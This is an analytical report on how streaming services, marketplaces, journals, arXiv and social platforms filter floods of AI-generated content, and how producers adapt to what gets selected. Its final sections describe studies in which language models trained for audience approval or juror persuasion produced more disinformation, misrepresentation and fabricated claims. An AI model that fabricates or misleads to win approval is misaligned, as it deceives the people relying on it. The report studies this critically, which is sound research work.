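CGTrader filters mainly by quality. Its chief executive, Dalia Lašaitė, says in 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* that the site prioritizes signals such as sales and buyers' ratings. Buyers can also spot many flaws by inspecting previews and specifications before they pay.

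AI models made up 2.6% of purchases but only 1.1% of revenue, so their average price was about 42% of that of other models. Sellers may charge less because AI models cost less to make, but buyers also complain about quality. In CGTrader's survey, 20% had tried AI and found it not good enough, 7% used it only with heavy editing, and 5% found that it worked well. Among people who buy models for 3D printing, about 4% found that it worked well. A print file with a hole in its surface or the wrong scale fails on the printer, so buyers discover soon after the sale defects they couldn't see on the screen.

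CGTrader's business depends on its designers, so it has a reason to tell them that buyers still value their work. But it has also partnered with the Chinese technology company Tencent on AI tools, which gives it a commercial interest in AI as well.

Results from other markets are mixed. *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 2025 Stanford study in which users of an online art marketplace gravitated toward AI-generated images. It also reports an estimate by Dennis Zhang, a marketing professor at Washington University in St. Louis, that AI coding agents had increased the number of new smartphone apps by about 160% by April 2026, compared with two years earlier. The number of apps with more than ten reviews fell significantly, although Zhang's data don't establish that AI was the cause.

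Zhang suggests two explanations. AI lets inexperienced people make apps, and their apps may be worse. Consumers may also want products with a human touch, and would then avoid an AI-made app even if it worked perfectly. Only the first explanation would mean that consumers are filtering by quality.

### Filtering by origin

Deezer keeps every track its software detects as fully AI-generated out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Wendel counts more than 42 million such tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer attributes AI music's low share of streams, 1–3%, to this rule, so that share doesn't measure how much AI music people would play if Deezer recommended it like any other music. AI's share of uploads grew from roughly 10% in January 2025 to over half in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Michigan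 Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) found no sustained, matching rise in listening, but we would expect that under Deezer's rule whatever the quality of the songs.

In July 2026 Deezer also announced that it would take down AI tracks that nobody had streamed for at least six months. Deezer may therefore delete good AI songs that went unplayed because it never recommended them.

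The playlists of people arriving from other services hint at what happens under different rules. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other platforms in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Because a single track is enough to count, AI tracks could still be a small share of the total. If everyone had 500 tracks and AI tracks were scattered among them at random, the figure would reach 57% if only about one track in 600 were AI-generated.

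In the accompanying survey, 74% of music streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. The survey respondents were not the listeners who had switched to Deezer, and those listeners may not be typical, since Deezer advertises its AI labels. If both percentages held for the same group, at least 31% of its members would have AI tracks but believe they had none.

Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones, so it probably isn't a large source of error. On a peak day, with about 90,000 uploads of each kind, it would miss around 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 9 human ones. However, Deezer licenses the detector to other companies, so it benefits if they believe that AI music is a serious problem and that the tool is accurate. The figures also apply only to fully AI-generated tracks, and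 a song with an AI melody and a human singer is harder to classify.

Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, objects to filtering music by origin. Geudens argues that excluding AI artists from discovery protects a class of producers rather than listeners' taste, which seems partly right, since an origin filter lets through any amount of bad human music. Geudens also argues that platforms already know how to punish spam and bad music. That seems too optimistic, because testing 90,000 AI tracks a day on just five listeners each would take 450,000 daily plays.

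The value of the exclusion depends on how many good songs it removes. Suppose half of all uploads are AI-made, and one in 100 human uploads but only one in 1,000 AI uploads deserves recommending. Excluding the AI tracks then halves the number of tracks the service has to test and loses only about 9% of the good ones. If AI uploads were as good as human ones, excluding them would lose half of the good songs. Deezer can't easily find out which case is closer to the truth while it keeps AI tracks from getting plays.

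Some music charts exclude AI-generated songs even when listeners have made them popular. Milmo (2026), in *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden’s official charts*, reports that a partly AI-generated song by a singer called Jacub topped Spotify's rankings in Sweden, but the country's official chart barred it. TechSpot's *AI music can no longer chart in Australia* (2026) describes a similar rule there for wholly AI-generated music. Tate (2026), in *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*, reports that the major record companies want such bans worldwide. These bans would also reduce competition for the companies' own artists. A guest column, Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), objects that such rules ignore AI-assisted writing. A person who records an AI-written song could qualify for a chart that rejects the same song with an AI voice.

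### Filtering out fraud

Streaming services pay royalties according to plays, so fraudsters can upload songs and have bots play them. Deezer judged up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its catalog. It pays no royalties on fraudulent streams. If the 85% figure also applied in mid-2026, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up less than 0.5% of all streams.

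The 85% fraud share depends partly on Deezer's own recommendation rule. Suppose bots account for 85 of 100 streams of AI music. If recommendations added 200 genuine plays, the fraudulent share would fall to 28% (85 of 300), even though the number of bot streams stayed the same.

The figure also describes streams, not tracks. Bots can play a few thousand tracks millions of times while millions of others get almost no plays, so it doesn't show that most of the AI music on Deezer "is fraud", as The Next Web's headline claims, though Deezer does consider fraud the main purpose of the uploads. Most streaming fraud doesn't involve AI music, either. Even if AI tracks made up 3% of all streams on Deezer and 85% of those streams were fraudulent, they would account for only about a third of the platform's fraudulent streams.

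Stopping this fraud protects other musicians' royalties, but bots will play a good song as readily as a bad one.

### Labels and switches

Labels leave more of the decision to listeners. Deezer has tagged AI-generated albums since June 2025, and before the end of 2026 it is due to add a switch that hides AI tracks, albums and artists from search results. Deezer will keep them out of recommendations even when the switch is off.

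In the November 2026 survey, 80% of respondents wanted labels on both AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, and 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Many people apparently want to know when a song was made with AI but don't always want to avoid it.

A label shows an item's origin, but the item's quality may remain as hard to judge as before. The label can also lower people's opinion of the item, as it did in Porter and Machery's poetry experiment. Rogelberg mentions a Pew Research Center poll in which half of Americans said they liked a painting less after learning that AI had made it.

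TikTok lets users ask for more or less AI-generated content, but the request's effect on the ranking algorithm may not last. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well TikTok accounts could get rid of unwanted topics. Marking videos "Not Interested" worked best, but the button was hard to find, and many feeds filled up with the topic again after the accounts stopped marking videos. The audit covered topics rather than AI origin, so TikTok's AI control may work better. The effect of Deezer's switch should last longer because it relies on a fixed label and doesn't have to infer what a user wants.

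### What new accounts see

Kapwing used one new account on each video platform. TikTok shows new users popular videos for a broad audience until it has data on their preferences, so the 59% describes what a new user sees. A user who dislikes AI videos might see far fewer over time. One heading in Kapwing's TikTok report gives the share as one in three, which doesn't match its count of 294 videos out of 500.

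The counts also don't show how much of the available video was slop. If 59% of suitable new videos on TikTok were slop, a feed that ignored quality would also be 59% slop. Kapwing says it can't tell whether YouTube's algorithm or the number of uploads explains the 21%. It made the YouTube count in October 2025 and the TikTok count in May 2026, so some of the difference between the platforms may come from seven months of growth in AI video.

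Kapwing's rule for counting slop mixes a video's origin with its quality. On TikTok, Kapwing counted every video with obviously AI-generated visuals, along with low-quality compilations that had AI scripts and voices. The count would therefore include a beautiful AI animation but miss a careless AI video that looked real.

The differences between subjects are more informative. Kapwing examined 10,742 videos on the pages of popular TikTok tags and classed 57.4% of those in the Kids category as slop, compared with 35.0% in Science and Education, 33.8% in Health and 1.3% in Fashion. Children's cartoons may be easier to generate than convincing clothes, but the ranking also fits what viewers can notice. In one video for preschoolers, a Cookie Monster lookalike counted cookies, but the numbers didn't match the cookies on screen. A child still learning to count can't reject the video for that error,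 and an adult watching a health video to learn something may similarly miss its mistakes.

### Low averages and large hits

A few AI items can become very popular even when average demand is low, because even rare successes add up when the supply is huge. At 90,000 tracks a day, Deezer receives about 33 million AI tracks a year. If one in a million became a hit, there would be about 33 AI hits a year, even if almost nobody played the rest. Cumulative advantage can then make a few of those hits very big.

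One example on YouTube is the Indian channel Bandar Apna Dost, which features a realistic AI-generated monkey in human situations. When Kapwing checked, the channel had 2.07 billion views from just over 500 videos, or about 4 million per video. In music, Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* (2026) reports Kapwing's estimate of the leading acts' earnings from Spotify and YouTube.

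An AI-generated song, "Rubberz" by the rapper Fenix Flexin, also seems to have reached the Hot 100, the main American singles chart. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) calls it both "genuinely terrible" and a breakout hit. If Stereogum's opinion is fair, popularity promoted weak AI output in this case. But Fenix Flexin was already known as a member of Shoreline Mafia, so the song had an advantage that an anonymous upload would lack.

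Some chart successes are much smaller than they sound. "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country song downloads in November 2025. The Week's *The most downloaded country song in the US is AI-generated* points out that a few thousand purchases are enough for the top spot because so few people still buy downloads. At the time, the song was not on Spotify's or Apple Music's daily country streaming charts.

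## What do editors, reviewers and moderators do when submissions exceed what they can read?

A streaming service can learn about a song by playing it to a few people, but judging a scientific paper or a report of a software flaw usually takes an expert hours. Editors therefore start with a quick screen. Suppose a screen passes 80% of good work and 10% of weak work. Out of 100 good and 900 weak submissions, it passes 80 good and 90 weak, so 47% of what passes is good. If the number of weak submissions rises to 9,000, only 8% of what passes is good, even though the screen is just as accurate.

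The number of submissions that need a careful reading also grows, from 170 to 980. An editor who can still read only 170, and picks them at random, reaches about 14 of the good ones, so a good submission's chance of a careful reading falls from 80% to 14%. Bringing the good share of the pile back to 47% would mean passing only 1% of weak work, and a stricter screen takes more attention when each submission is getting less. If researchers write *k* times as many plausible manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays the same, the checking time for each falls roughly as 1/*k*, according to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026). *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which strained reviewers make more mistakes, and those mistakes encourage people to submit more, which adds to the strain.

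Monthly submissions to arXiv, an archive where scientists post papers before peer review, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

### Why polished prose stopped signaling effort

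Editors used to be able to judge a paper partly by its writing. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes the well-written paper as a proof of work, because a fluent, orderly manuscript took effort and suggested that the research had too. The inference was never very reliable, but it helped as long as good papers were polished more often than weak ones. If 80% of good papers and 20% of weak ones are polished, seeing polish quadruples the odds that a paper is good. If AI tools raise those figures to 95% and 90%, seeing polish raises the odds by only about 6%, so it is hardly worth an editor's attention.

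Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in 2.1 million papers posted to three archives between January 2018 and June 2024. They used word patterns in abstracts to estimate when each author began writing with a language model. Adopters then posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who had not adopted the models, depending on the archive.

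The researchers also scored the complexity of the writing using sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

The study can't establish that AI caused either result, because authors who adopt it early may differ from those who don't. The data also end in mid-2024, and later models write differently and do more of the research.

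Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT's release. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the detection program Pangram to score the abstracts for AI writing and compared the scores with editors' decisions.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise and resubmit |
|---|---|---|---|
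| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors probably didn't recognize which papers were heavily AI-written, but they judged those papers worse and rejected most of them before review, so smooth prose did not get weak papers through. However, when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer made a significant difference. Heavy AI use may mostly be a sign that an author's papers would have done badly anyway.

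Both studies found that AI prose is harder to read, but they differ on what difficult writing indicated before AI. Kusumegi and colleagues treat complex writing as a traditional sign of merit, while editors at *Organization Science* were less likely to immediately reject submissions with easier abstracts. Complex writing was therefore an unreliable sign of quality across fields even before AI.

Editors at other journals have mixed experiences. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel discussion among journal editors, Albert describes receiving more incoherent papers and rejecting them quickly. But AI can also make a paper more coherent without fixing its less visible flaws. Xie says careful authors use AI to improve their presentation, so fewer papers are easy to reject at the first screening and more go on to associate editors.

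Some evidence suggests that selection has become worse. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports an estimate, based on 18,787 submissions, that acceptance now predicts later citations less well. But acceptance and citations are both proxies for merit, and citations measure popularity, so reviewers haven't necessarily become worse at judging merit.

### Closing, capping and charging

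An editor can stop accepting submissions. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* did so for some weeks in early 2023, when it was receiving machine-written stories by the hundred. In late 2025, after what 404 Media calls an onslaught of AI-generated research, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. The maintainers of curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet, kept accepting reports of security flaws but stopped paying for them at the end of January 2026, after fewer than one in 20 of the reports they received in 2025 proved genuine. These measures save reading time, but they hurt people who had a good story, survey or bug report to send.

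Caps on submissions are a less drastic response. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month. It still received a record 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, and the total might have been higher without it. But the cap doesn't limit how many people submit one or two papers a month. Amazon's cap on self-published books is even looser, at three new titles a day, which allows one person more than a thousand a year.

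A cap can also improve what arrives, because it makes authors choose among their own papers. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, works out the effect when an author has *M* manuscripts whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and may submit only *K* of them. The average value of the submitted papers is then

$$1-\frac{K+1}{2(M+1)}$$

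An author with ten manuscripts and no cap submits all ten, and their average value is 0.50. A cap of two submissions raises the average to 0.86. If AI doubles the author's number of manuscripts to 20, the average under the cap rises to 0.93, and the editor still has only two papers to read.

This depends on authors knowing which of their papers are best. Lawford cites a survey at a computer science conference where the typical author put a paper's chance of acceptance at 70%, when the true rate was about 25%. This overconfidence does no harm as long as authors rank their papers correctly, and they seem fairly good at that. At the International Conference on Machine Learning, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

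The model also assumes that the extra manuscripts are as good as the earlier ones. If AI adds only weak drafts, the best two stay the same. Authors presumably rank their papers by how much they would gain from publication, which favors the paper most likely to be accepted over one that is risky and important.

*California Management Review* found its caps insufficient and began charging a submission fee in September 2026. Unlike a cap, a fee lets someone with five strong papers submit all five. In Lawford's model, a fee gives better results than a cap if all authors respond to it alike, but they are unlikely to, since a fee that a well-funded laboratory can easily pay can stop a graduate student from submitting at all. When authors have ten manuscripts each and there is room for two, the cap does better once the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee exceeds about 15% of the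 average sensitivity.

### Bans on AI use and bans on carelessness

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, prohibits AI-written answers. Gao and colleagues report that it does so partly because anyone who wanted an AI system's answer could have asked for one directly. Yelp prohibits AI-written reviews, which makes sense however well the models write, because a chatbot has not eaten at the restaurant it is reviewing.

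For scientific papers, such a ban would exclude many promising submissions. *Organization Science* invited authors to revise 485 papers after ChatGPT's release, and 156 of them had AI scores above 15%. Rejecting everything above that threshold would have removed 42% of submissions, but also about a third of the papers the editors thought worth pursuing. A 70% threshold would have removed 10% of submissions and only 3% of the promising papers. The higher threshold looks like a good tradeoff, at least until authors learn what it is and adjust their papers to score below it.

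A narrower kind of rule targets AI output that nobody has checked. In August 2025, English Wikipedia editors agreed that administrators may delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs of being unchecked AI output, such as a leftover chatbot reply addressed to the user or references to works that don't exist. arXiv adopted a similar standard in May 2026. According to 404 Media, it bans authors for a year if a paper contains incontrovertible evidence that they didn't check what a language model wrote.

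Invented references are convenient to look for because a moderator can confirm that one is fake without understanding the paper. They are also becoming more common. The Next Web cites a study that found at least one invented reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. But if the latest rate held at arXiv, its rule would catch only about 146 of the 40,363 papers from September 2026, though it might deter others. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcome the ban but doubt that arXiv can police it at this scale.

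### When reputation or software replaces reading

Editors who can't read every paper can screen by author instead. Since January 21, 2026, first-time arXiv submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, Library Learning Space (2026) reports. Before that, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. CERN Courier reports that arXiv also requires outside approval in some cases before it lifts a suspension. The suspended person must submit, typically three times, work that has passed peer review elsewhere.

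Selecting by reputation can be sensible for an editor and still lose most of the good work. Suppose established authors send 200 papers, of which 30% are good, and newcomers send 1,800, of which 5% are good. Reading only the established authors raises the share of good papers from 7.5% to 30%. It also discards 90 of the 150 good papers, because newcomers sent nine times as many papers. The editor never finds out how many good papers were lost, because the newcomers' submissions go unread.

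On the editors' panel, Hswen warns that overwhelmed editors may keep publishing familiar voices and overlook early-career researchers and new ideas. Kusumegi and colleagues have a related worry about language. AI adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89%, compared with 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. AI seems to have made publishing easier for people who write in a second language, and judging by pedigree would make it harder for them again.

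It isn't clear that AI has done much to lower the barrier at journals for authors outside English-speaking countries. *Organization Science* immediately rejected submissions from teams based entirely outside those countries about 32 percentage points more often than other submissions, after adjusting for readability and AI use. Using AI did not narrow that gap. The papers' topics, methods and framing may explain part of it.

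Software can screen every submission, but it tends to leave the hard cases to people. At arXiv, a quality-assurance tool or a moderator can hold a paper for closer review, and CERN Courier reports that the number held has grown faster than the rejection rate. Some reviewers have begun to write their reports with AI. Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI-written reviews at *Organization Science* paid more attention to theory and less to data than human ones, which could favor papers with strong theory and bad data.

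### What moderators remove

Moderators on social platforms mostly decide whether a post breaks a rule, and dull or mistaken posts usually break none. Of the 40 platforms Gao and colleagues studied, only five restricted AI-generated content over ownership, value or quality. Two of them, Pixabay and SoundCloud, only required users to have the legal rights to what they post. The other three were Stack Overflow, Yelp and Medium. Medium keeps fully AI-written articles out of its recommendations regardless of quality.

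*Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists platforms' newer measures, which similarly deal with abuse and with whether content is AI-generated. Snapchat no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, Pinterest lets users limit AI content, and Reddit has stepped up its action against AI spam. Even perfect enforcement would leave most judgments of quality to the ranking algorithm, since removing the worst few percent of posts hardly changes the average.

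In July 2026, LinkedIn tried to get closer to selecting for quality by adding a "seems like AI slop" button for posts that users find poor or too reliant on AI. The company's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, conceded that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). The clicks help LinkedIn adjust the models that run its feed. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that more than a million people used the button in its first two weeks, and that members' views of what LinkedIn classifies as slop were down 40% from a few weeks earlier.

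That drop is hard to interpret. LinkedIn decides what counts as slop, and it was adjusting its classification during the same weeks. It also strengthened its bot detection and announced the end of a tool that rewrote users' posts with AI, so the button may not explain the whole drop. Outsiders and the company also disagree about the size of the problem. Pangram's developers classed more than 40% of LinkedIn's long posts as fully AI-generated, while Shibu (2026), in *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?*, reports that LinkedIn disputes such estimates.

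The word "seems" also matters. Readers in Porter and Machery's poetry experiment tended to attribute poems they liked to humans, and LinkedIn users may likewise call a post AI slop because it annoyed them. They might not flag a well-written post that contains an invented statistic.

### Errors by detectors and moderators

AI-detection software has improved a great deal. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) reports that studies from 2023 often found accuracy below 80%. In a 2025 test cited by Gartenberg and colleagues, the detector Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI texts.

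The share of flags that are wrong still depends on how much of a site's content is AI-written. At the worst of those figures, a detector falsely flags 1 human text in 1,000 and misses 3.8% of AI texts. About one flag in 600 is then wrong on a site where 40% of posts are AI-written, but about one in 11 is wrong where only 1% are, and a moderator there who trusts every flag will accuse a fair number of honest people. Thirteen platforms in Gao and colleagues' study added AI labels automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal a mistaken label.

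Human moderators also make errors, and these may affect some groups more than others. Gao and colleagues cite research by Mink and colleagues in which people reviewed fake LinkedIn profiles made with AI. The demographic identity a profile presented biased the reviewers' decisions.

Asking users to declare their AI use avoids some of these mistakes, but if audiences think less of labeled items, people with good AI work have a reason to hide that they used AI. In a model by Wu and colleagues, requiring disclosure is best for a platform only when AI content is moderately valuable and moderately cheaper to make than human work. When AI is very good, requiring disclosure can suppress high-quality items.

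### Where checking is cheap

Mathematicians can screen submissions with a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. In the opening example, the pass rate for wrong proofs would fall from 10% to practically zero, and rejecting 9,000 wrong proofs would take some computing time but none of an expert's time. Anyone who runs the program can find errors that a tired referee might miss. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims, but that is usually far quicker than reading the proof.

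The checker doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving or why it is true. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. The proxy worked well when people wrote the proofs, because they could seldom settle a famous problem without finding ideas that others could use. AI can now produce a correct proof that nobody can follow, much as it can produce polished prose without a writer's effort.

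Kostakos proposes dividing peer review between AI models and people. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length that software can verify. Models would check the experimental record in the appendix, and human reviewers would read the brief and judge whether the research was worth pursuing. This would save reviewers a lot of reading. But AI can polish a brief as easily as a full paper, and software can confirm that the data produce the reported numbers even when the experiment measured the wrong thing.

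A tester can often show that a software flaw is real by making the program fail, but somebody then has to repair it without breaking anything else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI had found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after the programs, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. The ledger may lag behind the repairs, and some reports were probably recent. Still, if a maintainer receives ten genuine reports a week and can repair only two of the flaws, better screening won't help with the other eight.

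## How do producers adapt AI output to what gets selected?

Feeds, buyers and editors choose among existing items, but producers can see which items did well and make more like them. Copying a hit, reusing its prompt, or training a model on the clicks it received plays the role of inheritance in the breeder's equation. A trait that one month's ranking happened to favor can then become common in the next month's supply.

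### Why quality and tricks rise together

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can attract an audience in two ways. They can invest in quality *q*, for instance by checking facts, or add gaming tricks *x*, such as a sensational headline. In one of their examples,

$$\text{engagement}=q+x,\qquad \text{cost}=q+\gamma x,\qquad \text{benefit to the user}=q-\frac{x}{t}+\alpha$$

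γ is the cost of tricks relative to the cost of quality and is less than 1, *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is what an item made with no effort is worth to the user. The platform shows each user the most engaging item available, excluding items whose benefit to the user is negative, because those would make the user leave.

Tricks add as much engagement as an equal amount of quality and take less effort, so creators use as many as users will tolerate. To add more, a creator must first improve quality enough to keep users from leaving. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, and the best-researched video may also have the most lurid title.

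Immorlica and colleagues tested this prediction with survey data from Twitter. They used the anger readers saw in a tweet as a proxy for tricks and its number of likes as a proxy for quality. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support, because likes are a form of engagement and the correlation may only mean that anger attracts likes.

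The model also implies that cheaper tricks can raise the quality people consume. Suppose two creators compete for an audience worth 1 to the winner, with *t* = 1 and α = 0. In equilibrium, the winner spends two thirds on average. If tricks cost half as much as quality, the winning item's average quality is 0.44. If tricks are free, creators put all their spending into quality, and that average rises to 0.67. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms should publish their ranking formulas, because creators would then waste less effort learning to game them.

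Users gain nothing from the extra quality in this example, because creators add tricks until the benefit to the user is zero, however much effort the tricks take. If a platform picked at random among acceptable items, creators would have no reason to put effort into quality or tricks, and users would get α. If α is positive and all users have the same tolerance, users are therefore worse off under engagement ranking than under random recommendation. If α is zero or negative, they get zero either way. For audiences with two levels of tolerance, the researchers constructed some cases where engagement ranking is better than random recommendation and others where it is worse.

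A varied audience can also reduce quality. If each creator must aim at one of ten very different groups, winning a group brings only a tenth of the audience and justifies only about a tenth of the investment. Ranking by engagement can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality would.

### When AI makes both cheaper

Immorlica and colleagues don't model AI, so the following is an inference from their equations. If AI halves the cost of both quality and tricks, the winner in the two-creator example still spends two thirds on average but produces twice as much of each. Quality rises from 0.44 to 0.89, but the benefit to users remains zero.

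The result is much better if AI reduces the effort needed for quality more than the effort needed for tricks. Suppose a unit of quality now takes 0.4 units of effort and a unit of tricks still takes 0.5. Quality is then the easier way to gain engagement, so creators stop using tricks, and the winning item has a quality of 1.67, all of which benefits the user. This is plausible because AI can save days of work on research or animation, but little time on a sensational headline, which never took long to write. However, AI also makes it easy to test a hundred headlines and keep the most effective one.

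AI may also raise α by making effortless items more watchable. Users would get the full benefit of this improvement under random recommendation, but under engagement ranking it would let creators add more tricks.

All of this depends on users noticing tricks and judging quality correctly before they decide whether to stay. If users don't notice that a statistic is invented, it may increase engagement without making anyone leave, so its creator doesn't have to make up for it with quality.

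### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained language models to win over an audience that could not check their claims. They used two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

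A model wrote two messages for each of 1,024 training items per task. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members, who gave their thoughts and chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model in one of two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* trained it to imitate the message that the majority chose, and *text feedback* also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items for five problems. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem.

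| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama before | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
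| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten combinations of model and problem got worse under both methods. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter with text feedback but remained more common than Qwen's.

The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, which is too large a change to be chance. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14%, but that is only about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. El and Zou's abstract pairs this 14% with a 6.3-point gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method. The 14% came from training with text feedback, where Llama's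 sales gain was 5.9 points. This means that simulated customers chose its pitches 55.9% of the time when the alternative was the untrained model's.

The added falsehoods can explain only a small part of these gains. After training, about 3 more of every 100 Qwen posts contained disinformation. Even if all of those posts won because of the disinformation and would otherwise have had an even chance of winning, they would account for only about 1.6 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 of 5.9 points. Most of the gains must have come from other changes, such as livelier wording. Disinformation seems mainly to have risen alongside these changes, which makes it easier to remove without losing much of the gain.

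The check for disinformation was also narrow, because it flagged only numbers that were missing from the source. It would count a true figure from the model's training data as disinformation and miss a false claim that contained no number. One flagged post reported 80 deaths in a bombing, when the article reported at least 78. A different check found a pitch that described a watch case as silicone, although the product description named no material.

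The simulated audience saw only the two messages, so it had no way to check whether details were invented. It was also an odd sample of the public, with biographies that included those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Populist language and misrepresentation increased again, by 19% and 18% on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from 2.70% to 4.79% with text feedback but fell slightly with rejection fine-tuning.

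Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, choosing them over pitches Llama wrote before text-feedback training in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Only 38 people made these choices, using pitches for 49 products, so the result is less certain than if all 925 choices had been independent. It also concerns only persuasion. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could use outside knowledge to penalize fabrication, in which case training on their choices might produce less of it.

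### Stronger training, and a result that points the other way

The closest thing to a replication found a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented claims. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a simulated juror, and its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved toward conviction.

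Training raised the average shift in a stubborn juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. The juror began at a 10% probability of conviction. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Both models also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

The difference from El and Zou's results may come from selection strength. Their writers learned from the better of two messages in a single round, while the prosecutors went through 100 rounds of reinforcement learning and could build on what had worked before. The tasks and judges also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

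Fabrication and logical argument were both among the tactics most strongly associated with changing the juror's mind, and the reward did not distinguish between them. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing their own fabrications as false, so some were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies.

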